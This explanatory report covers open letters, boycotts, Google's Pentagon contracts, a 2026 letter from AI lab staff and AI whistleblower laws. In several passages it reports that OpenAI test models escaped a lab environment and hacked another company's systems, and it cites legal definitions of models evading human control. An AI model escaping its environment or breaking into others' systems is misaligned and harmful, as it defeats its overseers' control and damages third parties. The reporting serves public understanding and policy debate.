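Data can survive the retraction of a paper, too. Police use the Y-Chromosome Haplotype Reference Database, which holds profiles from almost 350,000 men, to help assess whether DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect. Its curator removes profiles when a journal retracts the paper they came from. In October 2023 the database's former host, a Berlin hospital, told Moreau that it had removed data from a retracted study of almost 38,000 profiles. But thousands of the study's profiles stayed in the database because they had come from earlier papers that journals had not retracted.

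### Is withdrawal only symbolic?

Withdrawal is largely symbolic when a police force already has the data. Retracting a paper does not remove blood samples from a police laboratory, and taking down a dataset does not change face recognition models already trained on it. Researchers can also publish similar work elsewhere. According to Taipei Times (2024), Moreau thinks scrutiny at other journals may have pushed papers on minorities' DNA towards mid-ranking ones.

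But withdrawal also removes an institution's endorsement, and academics depend on that more than the police do. Moreau argues that journals should deny the credit of an international publication to researchers who collect biometric data as part of a system of oppression. A university scientist may need that credit for a promotion or a grant. If fewer scientists are willing to help, the police have less expertise to draw on, although no one has measured whether this has happened in Xinjiang.

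There is better evidence that institutions change their own rules. After Moreau's complaints, Springer Nature told editors in 2019 to take extra care with vulnerable groups. MDPI adopted a similar policy in 2021, though it had not retracted any of the papers. Taipei Times reports that *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* no longer accepts papers on forensic genetics. Rejecting such papers at submission avoids the need for a three-year investigation later.

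The withdrawal of Tiny Images had similar effects. Researchers had used the dataset in hundreds of papers before an audit found derogatory labels and offensive images in it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that includes the audit, credits the audit with inspiring the managers of ImageNet, another major dataset, to blur people's faces, and with inspiring PASS, a new dataset with no people in it. This is an auditor's own account of the audit's influence, but both changes gave researchers an alternative to using identifiable faces.

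Withdrawal may deter researchers less if retraction becomes more routine. The National Academies committee wants journals to separate retraction from misconduct, so that authors who made an honest mistake feel less ashamed to correct it. That could speed up retractions, but Moreau's approach relies partly on the loss of prestige. Journals could preserve some of that deterrent by stating in each notice whether the authors made a mistake or failed to obtain valid consent.

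## What have open letters and boycotts achieved?

Open letters have occasionally stopped an organisation from doing something, usually when it needed the people who signed them. Google gave up a Pentagon contract after about 4,000 of its employees objected in 2018. But other companies took over the work, and in 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, hours after more than 600 employees had asked it to refuse.

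A letter's success is easier to judge when it asks one organisation for one thing, such as cancelling a contract, because anyone can check later whether the organisation did it. Letters about the whole field ask an industry or a government to change direction. They may change many people's minds, but so much else happens at the same time that it is hard to say what a letter contributed.

### Five letters about single projects

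Researchers and technology workers have written several well-known letters about a single project:

| Target | Who signed | What they wanted | Response | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, a Korean university (2018) | More than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries | A promise that its new defence centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and no collaboration until then | The president gave the promise within days | The signatories ended their boycott, and the centre stayed open |
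| Google (2018) | About 4,000 employees | An end to its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and a ban on building warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons | Palantir and others took over the work, and Google dropped the ban in 2025 |
| Amazon (2019) | Dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award | An end to sales of its face recognition software to police | Amazon disputed the research behind the letter and kept selling | It paused police use in 2020 and extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
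| Springer Nature (2020) | More than 2,000 researchers and others | Withdrawal of a paper that claimed to predict criminality from a photograph of a face | The publisher said it had already rejected the paper | Springer did not publish it |
| Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher (2022) | 360 researchers | No specific action; they condemned the release of GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful forum posts that Kilcher had let loose on the forum | Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any actual harm | Hugging Face had already blocked downloads, but copies stayed available elsewhere |

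The first four ended roughly as the signatories wanted, at least for a time. That makes letters look more effective than they are, because people remember the ones that got a response. Suppose 10% of letters succeed, and journalists cover 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Out of 100 letters, the public would hear about eight successes and nine failures, and might conclude that letters work nearly half the time.

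Some failures are documented. Turner's (2026) essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* mentions that Google ignored a large petition against its contracts with US immigration authorities.

### Would it have happened anyway?

If Springer Nature's account is right, the letter did not cause it to reject the paper. The publisher said an editor had decided to reject it on 16 June 2020, about a week before the letter came out. Critics had already attacked the work online in May, when the authors' university announced it, and the university took the announcement down. The editor may well have noticed that criticism. Hugging Face also acted about two weeks before the 360 researchers condemned GPT-4chan, so their letter could at most discourage similar releases in future.

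Amazon paused police use of its face recognition software in June 2020, 14 months after the letter. The pause came during nationwide protests over the police murder of George Floyd and two days after IBM said it would leave the face recognition business. The protests explain the timing much better than the letter does. Still, researchers had published evidence that Amazon's software made more errors on darker-skinned women, which gave critics a specific reason to single out Amazon.

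KAIST said it had never intended to build autonomous weapons. If that was true, the boycott achieved little beyond a public statement. If it was false, outsiders could hardly check whether the university's plans had changed, because the centre continued to do military research.

Project Maven is the best evidence that a letter can change a decision. Google was already doing the work and had a commercial reason to continue, but about two months after the letter became public, it told staff it would not renew the contract. About a dozen employees had resigned by then. The protest also affected how the Pentagon saw Google. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report in which people familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations said some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract eight years earlier.

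### Where the work went

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company with close ties to the US military, took over much of the work. A police force that couldn't use Amazon's face recognition software could likewise buy from a competitor such as Clearview AI.

The Pentagon has since made itself less dependent on any one supplier. Journalists at The Intercept sued to obtain the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed similar deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. When it demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic drop contract terms against lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, it already had deals with the other three companies.

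Anthropic refused, and OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the Pentagon's deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic is challenging the label in court.

According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, a senior Pentagon official later said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would soon move the rest. The official had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could manage without the company. Even by the official's account, the move took around half a year, so Anthropic's refusal took up the Pentagon's time and effort.

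A refusal would achieve more if few others could do the work. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that eight companies had agreements covering AI on classified networks by May 2026. Employees would have had to win the same argument at several companies at once to deny the Pentagon a frontier model.

### How long the promises lasted

Google has promised several times to keep its AI out of weapons. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* lists these promises, starting in 2014, when DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018, DeepMind pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance that broke international norms.

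In February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions from its principles, less than seven years after adopting them. But Turner credits them with Google's decision in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract, worth far more than Google's part in Project Maven.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement of the change. He defended it by arguing that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and he maintained that the principles hadn't changed. Under the new version, Google asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that this isn't a principle, because people adopt principles to stop themselves from being persuaded otherwise later. Google can hardly apply the test to its Pentagon contract, since it won't know what the military does with the model on a classified network.

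The people who had asked for these promises had no say when the company withdrew them. Google had published its principles on its own authority, so it could change them without anyone else's agreement. Amazon could also end its pause on police use whenever it chose. KAIST faced a clearer penalty for breaking its promise, because the researchers could resume their boycott, but they would first have to find out what was happening inside a military research centre.

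### Letters about the whole field

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. No lab announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't yet training GPT-5, but Google announced in May that it was training Gemini.

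The pause letter set a deadline, so it was clear that the labs had ignored it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes the institute's next major statement, from October 2025, which set no deadline. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but no government has adopted the prohibition.

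Staff at the AI labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the letter's 1,134 original signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A week before the letter was published, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company.

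The letter's only request is that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for a slowdown now, although ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported it that way. The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI development if it begins to outrun people's ability to control it. They argue that no company or country can safely slow down while its competitors carry on.

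The letter's modest request made it easier to sign. Mowshowitz, who endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks it is about as strong as it could be while still attracting so many senior people. People could support it whether they thought the danger was close or merely possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential.

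Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, made on the evening the letter came out, which used LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employed:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

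Many of these employees don't do research, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the shares are weak evidence of what the average researcher believes. The signatories asked a government to act, though some of them already had the authority to slow their own company's work. They did not threaten to strike or resign.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, gave a different reason for signing. He wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. Two researchers at rival companies may both want to slow down, while each assumes the other would race ahead. A public list of signatories corrects that assumption, and each signatory knows the others have seen it too. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

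### What the US government has done since

The US government had begun to take a more cautious approach before the letter appeared. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order on AI security from 2 June and a national security memorandum from 6 June. This earlier shift and the alarm over OpenAI's escaped models may also have contributed to any later policy credited to the letter.

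In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had still not published it.

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to maintain internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Some companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, but the accord contains no mechanism for slowing development. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology.

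Amodei, who had signed both documents, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu presents the accord as Washington's answer to a series of AI safety failures and does not mention the letter.

In late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which is the closest thing to the international effort that the signatories requested. It could help the two governments avoid misunderstanding each other in a crisis. But Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump as saying that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading", which reflects the competitive pressure the signatories complained about.

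In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to analyse the technology's risks and opportunities, so its findings should arrive around February 2027. They may address the pace of AI development, but nothing the government has published so far would let it slow frontier development.

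An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) argued that none of the earlier calls for restraint had made "the slightest difference". That is hard to establish, since nobody knows what the labs would have done without those calls. The labs did not meet the demands, but they adopted some of their language. In September, when OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, Altman said, "We are pacing our progress." He may have used the phrase only because it was convenient.

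### An attempt to stop Google's Pentagon deal

Turner's essay shows in unusual detail how an effort to organise researchers can fail. It is one participant's account, written after he had resigned, and he withholds some of what people told him in private. Russell, Bengio and the others he criticises do not appear to have answered it publicly.

On 25 February 2026 Turner was in Paris for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to accept "all lawful use" of its models. Turner expected Google to face the same demand, and he wanted well-known researchers to speak out before it gave in.

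Turner caught Bengio leaving the building and asked for a statement. Bengio told him to send an email, and his office later declined without giving a reason. Turner then interrupted a lunchtime conversation to ask the same of Russell, who chairs IASEAI's steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association and to approach Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner.

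Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" at the closing session, but said it was up to other companies whether to side with Anthropic. The association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, asked for a show of hands, and almost everyone supported a statement defending Anthropic. Nitzberg then promised a poll of members and invited people to join so they could vote. If two-thirds agreed, Russell would sign on the association's behalf. Turner paid the $75 membership fee, but the association never held the poll.

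Turner reports that Nitzberg gave him several reasons over the following days. One seems to have been a lack of time, which Turner partly accepts because Russell had promised to act only if time allowed. Another was that Anthropic had by then said it would stand firm. This baffled Turner, because Anthropic's refusal was what he wanted the association to support. Google did not sign for another two months, during which Turner repeatedly asked Nitzberg for private help in reaching senior people there. He says he got no reply.

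He had more success inside Google at first. Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal. Dean and 17 other Google DeepMind employees then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to the New York Times report that Turner quotes, the signatures added to some officials' worry that Google might later back out of a contract.

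Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military use and a review body to enforce them. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Other senior managers assured him that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal.

Google signed on 27 April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that this was hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. A letter that arrives on the last day of a long negotiation has little chance of changing it. Turner signed this one even though he disagreed with its demand that Google refuse all classified work, because he thought a limit in the wrong place was better than none.

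### Why support did not become pressure

Nearly everyone in the Paris hall raised a hand, which carried no risk and did not commit them to anything. Only the association's leaders could turn that support into a statement, and they would have faced most of the consequences of angering the US government, while most of the benefit would have gone to other people. Each prominent researcher could also reasonably hope that another would speak first.

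In September 2025 the same researchers (Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Nitzberg) had all been willing to sign a general statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It proposed international bans on uses such as lethal autonomous weapons but did not name an opponent. Five months later the opponent was the Pentagon, which had just shown how it treated a company that refused it.

Turner considers whether they were saving their influence for a more important moment, but says this might explain only their public silence, not a refusal to make a private introduction. This is fair, but Russell and Nitzberg may have had reasons Turner never heard. Two days is also very little time for a young association to consult its members on a dispute with a government.

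Employees face a further problem, which is that managers can deal with them one at a time. Turner thought Google would cope easily with losing 100 ordinary engineers but would struggle without ten of its stars. Suppose ten stars threaten to leave, the company offers each a large bonus to stay, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing it. If the threat works only when all ten refuse, it has about an 11% chance of success (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). If five refusals are enough, the chance is above 99%. In practice their choices wouldn't be independent, since each person who accepts makes the others less confident.

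For this reason Turner's plan relied on one person, Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project and had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. This meant there was no coalition to split, but the plan depended entirely on what Dean was willing to do. Over lunch in March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner does not say what else they discussed.

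Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, based on the lack of binding limits in the final contract. This is weak evidence because, as Turner concedes, the Pentagon would have rejected the limits Turner proposed, and xAI would have supplied its own models anyway. Dean could therefore have pressed hard for binding limits and still failed to get them.

Dean left Google in August 2026, but Turner notes that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon deal. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an article about the lab's wider troubles, reports his departure alongside the news that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive.

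Far fewer people resigned than signed open letters. When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had left Google over the deal, a director who worked on Android phone security. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October in protest at its military contracts. EconoTimes, citing the BBC, adds that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. They left one at a time over several months, after Google had signed the deal, so the company never had to choose between the contract and a large group of people it needed.

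## What can insiders report, and to whom?

Insiders at frontier labs have legal protection in California and the European Union if they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. They have much less protection if the danger they see doesn't involve lawbreaking, or if they make their concerns public.

Outsiders need these reports because labs train and use their most capable models before anyone else can examine them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told journalists that it was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Training had started on 28 August, and OpenAI decided when to tell the public.

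### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the signatories' two main complaints: broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report violations, didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

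The letter asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them to tolerate open criticism and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. The money was in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. Such an agreement goes further than a nondisclosure agreement, which protects secrets, because it bars former employees from criticising the company even by repeating publicly known facts. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

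Most employees will not take that risk. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements deter reporting partly because employees don't know the terms are unenforceable. American securities regulators punish companies for imposing such agreements, even if they don't silence anyone. One company paid an $18 million penalty in 2024.

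### Whom an insider can tell

Managers can fix a problem fastest, and an insider can discuss confidential details with them. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let certain employees report dangers anonymously. It also requires them to send the employee monthly updates and show the reports to officers and directors each quarter, except any director accused in the report. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that a company can probably work out who sent a report, especially if few employees are allowed to use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying. An internal report may also achieve little if the directors chose to take the risk.

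A regulator is more independent and may be able to demand documents or impose fines. But the insider must either trust it with their identity or send a report too vague to trace. California exempts these reports from public records requests, but LawAI notes that the state does not require its attorney general to keep a whistleblower's name confidential.

Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, so they are a natural choice for reports about dangers that are still legal, but they can't order a company to stop a project. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term, and LawAI thinks a court might read it to exclude members of Congress.

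Journalists can create public pressure quickly, as Kokotajlo's case shows, and may agree to keep a source anonymous. But SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even if the danger is imminent. An insider who hands over documents may also face a claim for breach of contract.

Someone who resigns publicly can no longer be fired, but they lose their salary and any unvested equity. They also lose access to the project, so they cannot check whether the company changes course. Confidentiality agreements usually outlast the job, so many former employees can describe a danger only in general terms.

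### Three sets of rules

The laws differ in which of these routes they protect and for whom. SB 53 and the EU rules are in force, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill before the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Reporting tool open since November 2025; protection against retaliation scheduled from 2 August 2026 | Before Congress in August 2026 |
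| Who has protection | For catastrophic risks, employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents; for violations of law, all employees | Employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and others with a professional connection | Current and former employees; independent contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Suspected violations of the EU AI Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public, or a violation of federal law involving AI |
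| To whom | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The employer or a public authority; the public under strict conditions | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, legal fees and court orders; a state fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement and full back pay; further damages in some countries | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

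SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold, though the list has probably grown since.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. If a criminal directs the model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk does not count, however many people it threatens.

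Only "covered employees" may report such a risk when no law has been broken. SB 53 defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. Employees therefore have to guess whether they are protected before they report. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible.

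All employees may report violations of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about those risks. An engineer who discovers that the company skipped a safety test it had promised can therefore report it without having to estimate how many deaths could result.

An employee who sues has to show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This standard favors employees, but the $10,000 fine is a weak deterrent, because a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes. The risk of paying damages may deter it more.

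It is also unclear what California would do with a report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the whistleblower reports it has reviewed, which should give the first public indication of how many insiders use the law.

The EU protects a wider range of people, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to its whistleblowing directive. Insiders need only reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They can go public if the authorities fail to act within three months, or at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Countries have written this part of the directive into law differently.

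*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes how insiders can report to the EU's AI Office anonymously and answer questions through a secure inbox. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and describe its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Until 2 August 2026, insiders who reported violations of the AI Act relied mainly on this confidentiality. The directive's protection against retaliation was due to apply from that date, though Koivula and Koch expected some countries to adopt it late.

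The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over the developers of general-purpose models on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can therefore act on a report in ways that California's attorney general perhaps cannot. But WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so an insider's report may not lead to a swift order to stop a project.

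Most frontier labs are American, which limits how much the European rules can help. A researcher in San Francisco may use the EU's whistleblowing tool, but AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that EU law protects people from retaliation only if their contracts fall under it.

The American bill would fill the largest gap in SB 53 by protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. But in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to an added condition that the company must have failed to respond appropriately. The whistleblower might then have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the company could point to almost any response in its defence.

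Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the responsible Senate committee to support the bill. The House version had seen no action since its introduction, according to Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress has to pass every year. In August, Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance.

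### Three people who could fall through the gaps

Suppose an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that the lab has shown regulators only the flattering results. Outside evaluators work for separate testing organisations, often in unpaid partnerships with the lab. If the evaluator reports this, the lab could stop giving the organisation access to its models. SB 53 gives evaluators no protection, and Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill wouldn't either, because the evaluator is neither the lab's employee nor its contractor. The EU directive would probably apply if the evaluator had a European contract. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

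An academic who studies a released product from outside has even less standing. The EU's whistleblower tool is only for people with a professional connection to the company. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* describes a second tool that anyone can use, but it does not accept anonymous complaints and covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Although the lab doesn't pay the academic's salary, the academic may need an account with the lab to study its product. Sayidali and colleagues warn that companies can suspend the accounts of independent researchers who probe their systems, or sue them.

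An employee may also see a danger that involves no lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues use the example of the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in the summer of 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any American law would have protected them. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks, but the employee would have needed reason to expect more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill would probably have applied, since an employee could reasonably call a model that can break into other companies' computers a danger to the public.

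In Europe, the employee would have had to connect the danger to a violation of the AI Act. That may be possible, because the act requires developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of losing control of them. But Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether an insider can report risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model.

Military work is even harder to report. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and the EU directive excludes national security matters. The Google employees who objected to the company's Pentagon deal could hardly have used either law unless they had found something illegal.

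### Getting advice before reporting

Insiders often don't know whether what they have seen is serious enough to report, and asking a colleague may expose them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded by Karl Koch, offers a service called Third Opinion. The insider submits a question without revealing confidential information, helps AIWI choose independent experts, and discusses the question with them anonymously. The experts may say that the worry is groundless, which prevents a false alarm, or that it is worth taking to a lawyer. But they can judge only what the insider feels safe describing, and the details that make a project dangerous are often confidential.

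AIWI also refers insiders to lawyers, many of whom work for free, and offers grants towards insiders' legal defence. It describes these services in Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, but doesn't state how many people have used them. In AIWI's 2025 survey of insiders at frontier labs, one respondent wanted a dedicated channel that staff could be sure they were allowed to use. AIWI is an informed advocate for stronger protection. It supports the federal bill and had a small part in designing the EU's tool, and some of its staff helped write several of the main legal analyses in this field.

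Another organisation, Psst, offers insiders a digital safe where they can store encrypted information. They can ask for legal advice or choose to hear from Psst only if someone else deposits a similar concern. This is a form of information escrow, in which a third party holds a report and acts on it only when another one matches. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, makes the general case for it. Many people are willing to be the second person to complain but not the first, so each may wait forever for someone else to complain.

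Escrow works much better when many people know about a danger. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting alone and a 20% chance of depositing a report in escrow. If 20 people know, there is a 64% chance that at least one reports alone and a 93% chance that at least two deposit reports that can be matched. If only five people know, the figures are 23% and 26%, so escrow hardly helps with the most closely guarded projects.

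The American non-profit Callisto applied the idea to sexual assault at universities. A student could record an assault and have the report sent to the university only if another student named the same attacker. Callisto could match reports by the attacker's identity, but two AI researchers may describe the same project in different terms. Someone would have to read their reports to match them, and the insiders would have to trust that person. A match would also be weaker evidence in a lab, because two people may be repeating the same mistaken rumour, whereas two victims each describe an assault they experienced.

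### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Some insiders skip these channels and address the public directly. The researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first main stage in training a language model. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

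Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He also wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes his explanation of the problem: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

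The Next Web reports that he left Anthropic about four months after joining and two months before his equity would have vested. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up equity he had not yet earned. His willingness to do so is evidence that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't show whether his claims were correct.

The accounts by Nolan, Huamani and The Next Web mention no internal document, test result or accident that Coxon revealed. He described what his colleagues believed and why they carried on, which probably kept him from breaching his confidentiality obligations. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Anthropic must pause its planned stock market listing until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims, but Coxon had given regulators and other investigators little to examine.

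Current employees then said more than Coxon had. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed that staff believe AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both kept their jobs, at least at first, so they could speak about the company's current work.

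Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he published a plan to keep building. paddo concludes that the dispute was never about the facts. Whistleblowers usually expose something their employer denies, but Coxon and Amodei apparently agreed about much of the danger and differed over whether it was a reason to stop.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and argued that the free market, cooperation between companies and engagement with government could reduce the harm. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. The AI researcher Gary Marcus agreed that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Others could reply that the fear was not new. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey in which the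 typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

Politicians responded within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says the resignation led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same legislation. Representative Lori Trahan used the warning to promote the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal oversight of advanced models. Its sponsors had introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was still before House committees in September.

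SB 53 would have given Coxon little protection if he had spoken out while still employed, because he addressed the public rather than an authority, and a pretraining researcher may not be a "covered employee". The federal bill doesn't protect public warnings either. Gitau and colleagues want it to protect them when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Two of them, Ganz and Koch, left that proposal out of their own guide to whistleblower law, published the same month, because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States.

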